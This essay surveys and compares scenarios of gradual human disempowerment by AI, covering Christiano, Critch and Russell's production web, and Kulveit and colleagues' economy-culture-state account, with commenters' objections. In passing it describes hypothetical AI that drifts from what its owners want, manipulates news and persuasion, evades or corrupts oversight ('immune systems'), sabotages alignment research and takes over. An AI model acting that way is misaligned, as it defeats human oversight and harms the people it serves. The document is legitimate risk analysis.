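In the comments on the 2021 post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the AI systems it described seemed to be misaligned with their own users in the usual way. Christiano made a similar objection at greater length. Critch says that the web's companies roughly maximise production, and Christiano couldn't see why any company would do that if its systems were trying to do what its shareholders wanted. He accepted that competition forces firms to be efficient, but argued that a firm with aligned systems could also automate completely, join the web, produce as much as its rivals and then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food and oxygen were running out, he would expect aligned systems to work as hard at securing them as at building factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't sit down with the board and explain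 what was going wrong.

Critch answered that the board would already have stopped having such conversations. In his account, an automated chief executive starts by meeting the directors regularly so that they can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to carry on without meetings, even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never agree to stop together. Critch called this a failure of bargaining between companies and suggested that antitrust law contributes to it.

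He also preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but multiplying 0.9999 by itself that many times gives practically zero, so an almost perfect system might be far from good enough. The comparison works only if errors compound, since a small imperfection can stay small if errors cancel out or people occasionally correct them.

Christiano replied that Critch had described a misaligned system. In his view, an AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He also thought that preserving human values would cost very little. If one person saves 95 per cent of their income while everyone else saves 99 per cent, he estimated, that person's share will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.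 (If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his point slightly stronger.) Taxes usually move far more than that from high savers to low savers.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he expected companies that care only about growth to gain an important early advantage. People who wanted more influence would invest in such companies or copy them. The companies would also cooperate well, because "produce more" is easier to agree on than a complicated set of human values. Christiano asked for a concrete case and questioned why American and Chinese widget makers would cooperate better with each other than their two countries do. He argued that a firm that gave its methods away to foreign competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less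 if both benefited. The largest gap in his answer is that he didn't explain why the monopolies' owners couldn't make equally good bargains.

Christiano makes a good case that sufficiently aligned systems would protect shareholders, but he doesn't show that firms will have such systems when competition becomes intense. He also agreed that competitive pressure could lead people to deploy systems they hadn't aligned well enough. His objection is also limited to shareholders. A former wage earner who owns no shares would depend on tax-funded support or charity even if every company in the web served its owners perfectly.

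Carl Shulman thought the major powers were few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to accept some loss of efficiency. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. He also argued that if governments' AI advisers were reasonably honest, they would warn leaders that uncontrolled competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would keep reducing their control over their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power.

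Rohin Shah thought the story needs both AI systems that don't quite do what people want and people who can't agree to slow down. He thought it would be implausible if either problem were removed or made much less severe, and Critch agreed. This seems the best reading of the dispute, and it means that the order in which functions are handed to AI matters little. Christiano, who disputed much else, also thought that the differences between Critch's versions hardly affected how likely the worst outcomes were.

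### A revised order in 2023

Critch returned to the production web with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is responsible. The production web illustrates what they call diffusion of responsibility, in which no single group is mainly accountable for the harm. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell doubt this will always be possible.

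Critch and Russell's version changes the order again. Management software still comes first, but engineering software arrives before the web forms, and almost all companies have automated completely or closed by the time the self-contained pattern of trade emerges. Freight and logistics firms join the web. This version drops the switch to digital currencies, and auditors fail simply because the companies keep no records that people can easily read. The ending is also more open. At best, people shut the web down and then live through decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine; at worst, they fight the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

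Each company also now pursues a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and social status instead of maximising production. Its software learned these goals by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano's question about why an automated company would neglect its shareholders, since human executives sometimes pursue size and status at their shareholders' expense and software trained to imitate them might do the same. But it also makes his objection harder to avoid, because software that copies an executive's ambitions instead of serving the owners is misaligned with the owners.

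Critch and Russell attribute the handover to two competitive pressures. Companies automate their own work to act faster, and they prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster. This preference helps to explain how people lose their place in the economy. A family firm that makes good, cheap valves but answers emails the next morning would lose an order from an automated buyer that needs a price within a second. The buyer would go to a faster competitor, even if that competitor's valves were no better and cost slightly more.

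An auditor examining the companies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Critch and Russell therefore want one or more institutions to watch the whole "algorithmic economy" and judge whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. They add that unless other places adopt privacy laws like those of the European Union and California, such laws may only determine where harmful algorithms operate, which is the same problem that defeats the strict countries in version 1c.

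### Industries that can run without people

A year later, Critch focused more on which industries could keep going without people than on how they automate. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) reuses a diagram of the smallest set of industries that would remove humans from the economy as both producers and consumers, a process he calls "industrial dehumanization". He contrasts these industries with ones that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment.

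The distinction implies that some sectors matter more than others, but not which will automate first. A hospital run entirely by AI still has human patients, so automating it doesn't remove people from the economy. A mine and a steelworks can be part of a closed loop of the kind Alexander described, with no human customers. On this view, automating the materials industry is more dangerous than automating medicine, even if medicine adopts AI ten years earlier.

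The smallest set also has to be complete. If freight still depends on people, for example, so do the automated factories that need materials delivered. Someone who wants to keep the loop open should therefore worry at least as much about the last of these industries to automate as about the first. Critch doesn't draw this conclusion, and it might not hold for long, since a web that could build almost anything could presumably build its own lorries.

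He proposes instead to strengthen the industries that care for people, so that powerful businesses have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive. He chose healthcare and started a company in it. He calls this aim "regulatory capture" on behalf of humanity, meaning people would influence the rules much as a powerful industry lobby does now.

He gives a 35 per cent chance that humanity dies out because it loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which could do essentially all human work. He gives another 50 per cent chance that people survive those systems but then gradually cede control of the Earth and die out. So if humanity survives the arrival of AGI, he puts the chance that it later dies out this way at about three in four. These are his personal estimates and don't come from a model.

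Critch's account of the cause has also changed since 2021. He still thinks competition matters, but he now expects the slow process to succeed because some people will accept it. He calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate the change willingly and to gain power while it happens. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel this way. The sample is informal, and an opinion offered in conversation is weak evidence of what someone would do. But the argument gives Critch a different answer to Christiano, which is that perfectly obedient AI won't prevent human extinction if the owners of some companies don't mind it.

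One reader of the Alignment Forum version, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, thought that technology that could run an economy without people would probably kill everyone quickly by some other route first. Critch replied that he had already counted such cases in his 35 per cent. The same reader asked how people could keep control of regulation once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't. He said that humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines, and he hoped that healthcare would help them do so because its final customers are human.

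Another commenter doubted that political will would be the main obstacle, because most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The harder task may be getting them to agree that extinction is approaching and on how to respond. AI could help with both, and if the decline takes years, there would be time to use it.

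## 2025: economy, culture and state in "Gradual Disempowerment"

Critch hopes that people can keep some economic or political power over machines. Kulveit and colleagues start with the more basic question of why institutions take any notice of ordinary people now. Part of their answer is that institutions need people. A company can't neglect all its workers and customers for long, and a government can't neglect all its taxpayers and officials. Nobody designed this restraint. It exists because human labour and thought have never had a full substitute, and it would disappear if AI became one.

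A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), illustrated the idea with an argument from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about how rulers stay in power. If a country's tax revenue comes from skilled labour and transport, even selfish rulers will probably pay for schools, roads and perhaps hospitals. If it comes from gold mines close to a port, they can do without all of these.

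### Explicit and implicit alignment

Christiano used "aligned" to describe an AI system's motives. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions. In their view, an institution is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts. *Position*, a conference version of the 2025 paper, gives voting and consumer choice as examples. Implicit alignment comes from an institution's need for human labour and thought.

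Passengers have explicit influence over a railway when they switch to the bus or vote for a minister who promises better trains. Its workers have implicit influence, which is harder to see. The railway has to offer hours that drivers will accept and avoid orders that engineers would refuse or report to a newspaper. If software drives the trains and robots repair the track, passengers can still complain, but drivers and engineers no longer restrain the railway.

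Explicit influence would probably weaken too. Strikes only work against employers who need workers, and boycotts only work if customers have money, which most of them earn by working. AI could also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Online casinos already make money from addicts, but software might do this without being limited by scruples or a shortage of ideas, as human designers are.

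Earlier machines took over some kinds of work, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly everything, which would leave displaced workers with no other work to move to. Their argument depends on this premise, because if some essential work always requires people, those people keep some leverage.

Another commenter on Kulveit's post asked why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Someone answered that the people who do contribute care about their relatives. This explains why a society looks after its pensioners, but not who would look after everyone once hardly anyone contributed. No country has ever been able to do without most of its adults, so the central claim has never been tested directly.

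Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means losing influence while staying well off. A family whose income doubles while the economy grows tenfold lives better than before, but its share of total income falls by four-fifths. Absolute disempowerment means losing the ability to meet even basic needs. The same family would reach that point if richer buyers bid up land and energy prices until it couldn't afford food or heating.

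### The economy

In the economy, competition pushes firms to give AI their workers' jobs as well as decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. A firm can also copy the software in minutes, while a new employee needs years of training.

People lose influence over the economy mainly as their share of income falls. Firms produce what someone will pay for, and people can pay because they earn wages. If wages become a small part of total income, what wage earners want will have little influence on what firms produce. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at about 60 per cent and consumers' share of spending at about 70 per cent.

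Suppose labour's share falls to 20 per cent. The rest of this example depends on invented assumptions, chosen so that consumer spending starts at 70:

- GDP stays at 100 units, and everything except wages goes to the owners of capital, such as shares and property.
- Workers pay 20 per cent of their wages in tax and spend the rest.
- Owners pay 10 per cent of their income in tax, spend 55 per cent and save 35 per cent.

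| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 80 |
| Workers' spending | 48 | 16 |
| Owners' spending | 22 | 44 |
| Total consumer spending | 70 | 60 |
| Tax from wages | 12 | 4 |
| Tax from capital income | 4 | 8 |
| Total tax | 16 | 12 |
| Saving | 14 | 28 |

Total household income hasn't changed, but wages have fallen by two-thirds. Workers' share of consumer spending has dropped from 69 per cent to 27 per cent, so a firm that wants to grow should focus more on owners. If the government spends only what it collects, consumers and the government together spend 14 units less than before. For GDP to stay at 100, businesses have to spend 14 units more, perhaps on data centres and factories.

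Tax revenue falls by a quarter. Raising the tax rate on capital income from 10 to 15 per cent would easily restore the original total. It would be harder to restore the share that comes from wages, which would be only a quarter after the tax rise, compared with three-quarters before the change.

Growth could make this outcome much more comfortable. If GDP tripled while labour's share fell to 20 per cent, total wages would still be 60 units, and workers could buy as much as before if prices didn't rise. That would be relative but not absolute disempowerment. If every household owned an equal share of the capital, the average household would gain as much in dividends as it lost in wages.

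*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a long critical post on the forum LessWrong, finds the economic argument unconvincing. Its author grants that people will stop earning wages. But people own the capital, he argues, so they will also receive the income from it, and they can have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent. He expects wealth to become very concentrated but to stay in human hands.

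Kulveit replied that it is difficult to own a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. Someone answering on his behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter thought such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and so would concentrate wealth among the humans with access. That seems right, and it supports the critic's view that the economic argument alone points to a few people becoming very rich, not to humans losing all influence.

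Kulveit's other reply is stronger. Property rights and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so living on capital makes people rely more on the state. A worker who loses her savings to a thief can still earn next month's rent, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

### Culture

AI can make songs, jokes and news reports, and it can select which of them spread, as recommendation software already does. It can also be the audience, so if one company's AI system writes a product description and another company's system reads it before placing an order, the description doesn't have to persuade a person. There are incentives to use AI in culture because its content costs little, it can adapt that content to each person, and an AI companion is available at any hour.

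Culture drifts through selection. Ideas spread when someone repeats them, so until now they have needed living people. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. An idea that is bad for people could last much longer if AI systems repeated it to one another. The critic thought this was one of the paper's best points, but he also thought human consumers would still hold such ideas back. He expected people exploited by AI to visibly do badly and lose status, and others to copy those who were flourishing.

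Kulveit objected that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for money. He wrote that these accounts influence right-wing debate in America and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than their owners. The critic answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture and would therefore control what the systems produced. But an owner's control does little for the audience if the owner is a company competing for clicks.

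Another commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were nearly as witty. AI could end that shortage of witty writing. Even if groups friendly to humanity paid for only 1 per cent of all content, it might be about as entertaining as the rest, and people might prefer it. This is a good reason to doubt that whoever produces the most content will win people over. However, it holds only if people get to see the 1 per cent, which depends on the software that chooses what to show them.

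### The state

Governments can delegate much of their work to AI while leaving elected politicians in place. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says, and AI systems carrying out much of the administration. The incentives are to save time and money and to compete with other states. Human decisions may come to look like an inefficiency or a security risk.

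Tax is the clearest way the state could drift from its citizens' interests. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state with a rentier state, which is funded by income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people's work. Such a government has less reason to educate its citizens or bargain with them. In their example, most revenue would come from capital, and the government would gain more from keeping data centres running than from keeping workers healthy. AI could also do the work of officials and police, whose refusal to cooperate can stop a government today.

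The comparison has limits, because resource wealth doesn't always make governments unresponsive. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still needed its people for almost everything else. A government's need for labour doesn't reliably protect its citizens. One commenter suggested that this need has mostly kept even terrible governments from starving or killing a large fraction of their people, but the Soviet and Chinese famines of the twentieth century killed tens of millions, many of them farmers whose labour the state needed.

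The critic couldn't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were truthful and aligned. They would hear about the danger in advance, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. He accepted that most citizens might lose their influence but called this a concentration of power.

Kulveit replied that holding an office is different from controlling what it does. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Monarchs once had a large say in what these organisations collected and how the money was spent. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in either. Similarly, a government's AI systems might serve the state as an organisation while its human leaders merely approve what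 the systems recommend.

A commenter pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power quietly: Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. On that reading, the nearest equivalent would be a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in the rest. The history shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that the power can be lost without anyone noticing.

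The critic also asked why leaders wouldn't change the goals of systems that were escaping their control. Kulveit thought that aligning a government's AI with one person, such as a president, would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and that officials and citizens would fight it. Their opposition would be a real obstacle for a president, but it doesn't explain why a legislature and courts couldn't keep the systems under shared control.

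### Does the economy come first?

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) discusses the economy, then culture, then the state. This is only the order of presentation, but one critic took it to be causal and argued that if people kept their wealth, they would also keep their cultural and political influence. One of the paper's authors complained that he had ignored how the three losses reinforce one another. The critic replied that the order of the sections, and the arguments in them, had suggested that people lose economic power first and cultural and political influence afterwards.

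Kulveit and colleagues don't commit themselves to his reading, though it is understandable, because the loss of wages is the easiest part of the argument to picture. They allow that the systems may drift at different speeds, but they don't say which will drift fastest. All three drift because AI makes people less necessary, so none depends on another drifting first.

Changes in each system can also speed up changes in the others. Wealth pays for lobbying and media. Culture affects what voters will tolerate, and governments can write laws that let AI systems own property. The author who answered the critic was most worried about a sequence that starts in culture, with people becoming convinced that it is good to give AI as much power as possible as quickly as possible. The critic then agreed that culture could move that way even if people hadn't lost economic power.

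He also asked why, if the three systems start out good, they wouldn't keep one another that way. It's a fair question, since feedback can strengthen good tendencies as well as bad ones. For example, voters with money and reliable news can elect governments that protect both. The case for decline therefore depends on AI weakening human influence in all three systems faster than they can support one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this but don't measure it.

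People often expect the economy, culture or the state to fix problems in one of the others, a pattern Kulveit calls a "shell game". In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he describes telling people that automation will reduce their economic power, and being told that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why the state may stop responding to its citizens, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will prevent that. When he raises cultural change, they again propose an economic or political solution. He has met this most often among people who specialise in one of the three systems. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but the system expected to help may also be coming to depend less on people.

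In the labour-share example, suppose the government ignores the earlier tax rates, takes half of the 80 units of capital income and gives all 40 to workers. They have 60 units again, as they did before automation, but two-thirds of that now comes from the government, and a new government could stop paying it. Redistribution restores their income but makes them more dependent on political decisions. The critic suggested that the state could reduce this dependence by giving everyone capital and requiring them to keep it invested and live on the returns. They would then need the state to protect their property, but not to renew their payments every year.

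Some commenters thought Kulveit was overanalysing his critics. One had stopped after the summary because the scenario seemed unlikely, and said that most people who "bounce off" an argument do so for such ordinary reasons. Kulveit answered that he was describing people who did engage with the argument. Another commenter wanted him to work through what a state might look like in five years, and preferred the more concrete stories in Critch and Russell's *TASRA*. That request seems reasonable, because showing that a rescuer might fail doesn't show that it will, and a detailed example would make it easier to judge whether it would.

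### Misalignment and waiting

The most general objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. The critic guessed that humans losing all power despite technical alignment was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Much of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit meant AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and that handles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He thought gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems, but agreed that the problem would go away if alignment meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Even if AI met only Kulveit's more modest standard, the critic would still worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI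 that seeks power.

Another co-author suggested that people might knowingly give up the future. A leader could agree to let AI take over after a hundred years of being rich and powerful. If enough people made that bargain, others would have to match them to keep any influence. The same co-author expected safe AI to perform considerably worse than less safe AI, so competition could stop people from using a safety solution they already had. Critch and Christiano had agreed on much the same point in 2021.

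The critic doubted that moderately misaligned AI would stay that way. He argued that if the decline takes years, people could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment. Fairly well aligned systems would help to improve their successors, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, which would make this the more familiar story of power-seeking AI. He also argued that people could postpone much of the work, because a slow problem would give them time to study it and respond.

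Kulveit had answered a version of this argument six months earlier. People who expect future AI to solve the problem tend to imagine a system that represents them personally. The most capable systems are more likely to come from a large company or a government, which will already have let weaker AI change its incentives. Waiting therefore means relying on institutions that may have less reason to help later. The critic may still be right that people will understand the problem better when they can see it, but they have a reason to protect their influence before they need it.

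### Would people resist?

Kasirzadeh's accumulative account also involves several systems that affect one another, but harm plays a larger role in it. In her "perfect storm", manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights precede the final trigger. The scenario in "Gradual Disempowerment" requires neither a trigger nor visible damage, since an economy could grow and a government could become more efficient while both stopped serving people. There might therefore be clearer warnings in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Neither account requires the systems to fail in a particular order.

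Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaving out the ways societies fight back. He argues that people appear in them as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, but they expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. Jedlička finds this hard to believe, because disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

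He adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did. He also thinks the expectation of transformative AI could change society abruptly, whether or not the AI has arrived, and he calls this a "social singularity". If enough people became convinced that AI was about to make them powerless, they might help prevent that outcome by electing governments that restricted AI.

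Jedlička is right that a realistic forecast should include resistance, and Kulveit and colleagues do present their scenario as what happens if nothing changes current trends and incentives. His examples are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. He says himself that the machine-breaking had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their scripts. This is an example of implicit alignment, and AI would remove it if it could write the scripts. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

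Timing could also vary between countries. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume AI spreads fairly uniformly, although the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions. He expects worker protections to soften job losses in Europe, and the Communist Party to control how AI spreads in China. On this view, one country might automate its offices years before its government, while another did the reverse. He concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a revolution or sudden unrest interrupted them.

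## The three accounts compared sector by sector

Five functions come up often enough in the three accounts to compare. Each cell gives a function's place in the order, the kind of order (in brackets), and how much authority AI gets over the function. Labels such as 1a refer to the versions of Critch's story.

| Function | Christiano, 2019 | Critch, 2021 | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
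| Corporate management | First of four examples (telling). AI probably controls resources. | First in 1a and 1c, after engineering in 1b (events). AI advises, then decides, then controls resources. | Part of the economy, which comes first (telling). AI decides on hiring and suppliers. |
| Software engineering | No place. | After management in 1a, first in 1b (events). AI carries out the work and soon decides how to do it. | No separate place. Part of the general loss of jobs in the economy. |
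| Finance | Second example (telling). AI advises investors. | Fifth step in 1a (events and causes), first in 1d (events). AI controls resources. | Part of the economy (telling). AI decides on investments. |
| Culture | No place of its own, but AI persuades people throughout. | Only in 1d, from day 90 (events). AI decides what to publish, though nobody delegates this to it. | Second (telling). AI makes culture and decides what spreads. |
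| State administration | Third and fourth examples, police and legislation (telling). AI may make all police decisions, but perhaps only drafts laws. | Officials fall behind after firms automate (events, partly causes). They delegate nothing. | Third (telling). AI advises on laws and carries out much of the administration. |

Only Critch gives an order of events. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several forecasts of which sector goes first, but Critch doesn't endorse any of them, and he argues that the order makes no difference to the ending. Christiano describes his sectors side by side, as do Kulveit and colleagues.

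Business comes first in the order of telling in all three accounts, though two may seem to start elsewhere. Christiano opens *What failure looks like* with a campaign to win Bob's vote, but he uses it to explain a method, and his list of institutions begins with corporations. Version 1d of Critch's story begins with a new currency, but a company issues it.

Software engineering is a separate sector only in Critch's account, where it also produces tools for other handovers, such as the negotiation software in 1b. In 1d, the automated organisations (DAOs) run their own AI research and within about a month use it to design most of the machines that later operate their mines and factories. So handing engineering to AI could be an early cause of later handovers even if other work went to AI before it.

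### The state, culture and finance

In Critch's account, officials lose control without delegating anything to AI, while in the other two, governments use AI themselves. The three accounts would play out differently in a city's building inspectorate. In Christiano's version, the city judges the inspectorate by the number of complaints about unsafe buildings, and software lowers that number by making complaints harder to file. In Critch's version, the inspectors work as carefully as ever, but robots finish a housing estate between one visit and the next. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, software issues the permits, and the city no longer employs anyone who could refuse one.

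An independent survey of residents would expose the false figures in Christiano's city. It would do little in Critch's, where the inspectors' figures are honest but out of date. A law requiring human inspectors would help in the 2025 version, but in Critch's city it would preserve the slowness that caused the problem. Because the remedy for one problem can make another worse, a government that wants to protect its inspectorate has to know which it has, and it could have more than one. Christiano, for example, also considers a late stage in which government bureaucracies are so automated that their leaders no longer control them, which is close to the 2025 account.

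Culture differs in a similar way. In the 2019 and 2021 accounts, AI persuades people to get something from them, such as a vote or a business deal. By the later months of version 1d, almost everyone reads news that DAOs have selected to make their economy look good. Some religious leaders call the DAOs a miracle. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the DAOs appear to be doing good. Persuasion mainly wins the DAOs business partners and protects them from opposition, rather than building their economy.

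In Kulveit and colleagues' account, culture can change without anyone trying to persuade people. If thousands of companies use AI to write songs and choose which ones people hear, tastes can change in a direction that no company wanted. This is harder to guard against than secret propaganda, because there is nobody behind it to expose. A journalist could discover who runs the DAOs' news sites, and readers might then stop trusting them.

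The accounts in the finance row describe different activities. Christiano's investors own companies, the banks in version 1a move other people's money, and CoinMart, the company in 1d, creates money. Kulveit and colleagues mostly discuss decisions about where to invest. A pension fund could let AI choose all its shares while clerks at its bank still approved every payment, so the accounts could disagree about when finance is handed to AI and all be right. Anyone predicting that finance will be handed over first needs to specify which of these activities they mean.

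### Why business comes first

There are at least four reasons why businesses might delegate to AI before other institutions do in reality. Two appear in the accounts in some form, and the other two are inferred from the stories.

One stated reason is that businesses can measure results quickly. Profit is the kind of short-term, measurable goal that Christiano expects machine learning to pursue well, but he never says that this favours companies over governments. Richard Ngo, who found Christiano's story vague, argues in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) that the short-term gains from efficiency are usually easy to see and count, while the long-term benefits of not depending on others are not. For example, a firm that replaces its purchasing staff with software knows by the end of the quarter how much it has saved on salaries, but its accounts don't show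 that it can no longer do without the software.

Online media fit this explanation badly. A website can count the clicks on a headline within minutes, much sooner than a manufacturer can tell whether a new factory was a good idea. If quick measurement decided the order, culture should come before most of business, but Kulveit and colleagues put it second and Christiano leaves it out.

The other stated reason is that those who delay lose out to rivals. Critch treats this as the main cause of automation. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to both firms and states, and Christiano's post mentions it mainly for states.

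Competition doesn't easily explain why utilities would automate early. Critch puts them among the first industries in the production web, but a water company is often the only one in its area, so households can't switch to a competitor that responds faster. A monopoly might automate to save money or because its suppliers insist on it, but it wouldn't have to hurry.

Some sectors may also adopt AI early because few rules forbid it. This is an inference, but it fits the stories well. Nobody in version 1a asks a regulator for permission to install management software, and in 1d officials become worried only after the DAOs have spread. In version 1c, however, delegation also causes some of the lack of rules, because countries relax them to attract companies that have already automated. Share trading fits poorly too, since governments regulate stock exchanges closely, yet algorithms from many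 companies were already trading American shares by the 2010 flash crash.

The other inferred reason is that managers can delegate without public consent. A chief executive can often put software in charge of purchasing without asking anyone outside the company, while a minister who wanted software to decide asylum claims might need a new law. Critch comes closest to this idea in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, where he calls the automation of industry "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans". If that fraction includes the people who run companies, they may not need anyone else's agreement. Screenwriting fits this explanation badly, since the American writers' strike showed that managers can also face organised opposition. Some public bodies also need no more consent than a company does, as when a police chief buys software to plan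 patrols, which often doesn't require a vote.

Competition has the most support in the texts, and it probably explains the most. But neither competition nor quick measurement applies equally to all of business. A retailer learns within days whether its software set good prices, and may lose customers to a rival if it delays automating them, but it won't know for years whether it was right to expand into Brazil. On this reasoning, routine pricing should go to AI well before long-term strategy, and a government office with fast, countable work might automate before either. "Business first" is therefore too broad to be a useful prediction, even if each of the four reasons is partly right.

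The order in which an account lists sectors may also reflect how its writer thinks. Ngo thinks economic ideas have strongly influenced how people in AI safety imagine the future, and he names Christiano, Hanson and Shulman among those who often use them to make forecasts. A writer who thinks in terms of markets will naturally begin with companies, which would explain Christiano's list without implying anything about which institutions will automate first. It explains less about Kulveit and colleagues, who also begin with the economy but treat culture and the state as equally important.

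Ngo acknowledges that people with this habit correctly predicted how widely AI would spread and how much money investors would put into it. He offers several possible explanations. One, which he doesn't test, is that economic forces matter more in the short term, while institutions are stable, and political forces matter more over longer periods, especially once AI can wield political power. If so, business might really come first and the state later.

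Several commenters also thought his picture of economics was decades out of date, since economists now study trust, national identity and credible threats. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues nearly the opposite about longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future. It says they sometimes use too little economics, political science and law, and that using these fields tends to make bad futures look less likely. Economic reasoning may therefore have affected which sector comes first in these stories without making them gloomier.

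### Whether the order matters

Critch argues persuasively that it matters little whether a company automates its managers or its engineers first. It may matter more whether a society automates its companies or its government first, because a government can correct companies more easily than they can correct it. A government can tax companies, fine them or break them up. Companies can lobby or move abroad, but they have no authority over the government and no particular reason to act for the public.

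The length of time between the two handovers matters too. Suppose a country needs four years to notice a problem with its automated firms, pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. If the firms hand over their main decisions in 2030 and the ministries do so in 2040, the agency opens in 2034 and human officials can run it for six years. If the ministries follow in 2032, those officials have been gone for two years when the agency opens. Firms go first in both cases, but that order helps only when the gap is longer than the time needed for a correction. If everything went wrong within about a year, as Christiano thought possible, it would hardly matter which sector had gone first.

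A government that automates long after other sectors has an opportunity to correct them, but it also needs enough information and power to do so. In all four of Critch's versions, governments still rely on human officials when firms automate, and they fail anyway, even in version 1c, where they can demand detailed reports.

Christiano explains why giving regulators their own AI might not solve the problem. He calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking behaviour "immune systems", and argues that they work only if they understand more than the systems they are policing. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the immune systems have to be automated too. If their developers build them with machine learning, they may start seeking influence for the same reasons as the systems they were supposed to catch. Regulators who rely on people instead may be too slow, as in Critch's story.

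The sectors are causally linked, because automation in business gives governments a reason to automate their oversight of business. This may not be fatal, since a regulator could use AI only for limited tasks that people can check, such as finding transactions that don't match a company's accounts. Critch also supports a proposal by the researchers Clark and Hadfield to have organisations compete to provide AI regulation, so that regulation can keep up with the technology. He cites it as an example of a robust process that would protect people. It would be difficult to make sure that these organisations competed to be effective rather than lenient.

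The order in which sectors are handed to AI also affects where safeguards are needed first, and Critch's own proposal depends on that order more than his 2021 argument would suggest. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), he wants industries that serve people to gain enough from AI within about five years to keep pace with machines. He expects most of the risk of people gradually ceding control to come between 2030 and 2040. His plan therefore requires healthcare and similar industries to become powerful before the rest of the economy can do without people.

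Commenters doubted that it would work even then. One argued that machines can expand so much faster than people that any industry specific to humans would soon be too small to matter. Another found the division between industries that serve humans and those that serve AI suspiciously abstract, and expected a flaw to appear once Critch worked out the details. A hospital group might have a strong commercial interest in keeping its patients alive but no say over what mining companies do to the water supply. Critch answers that the industries serving humans could influence the rules for everyone else, but this again depends on a government that can enforce them.

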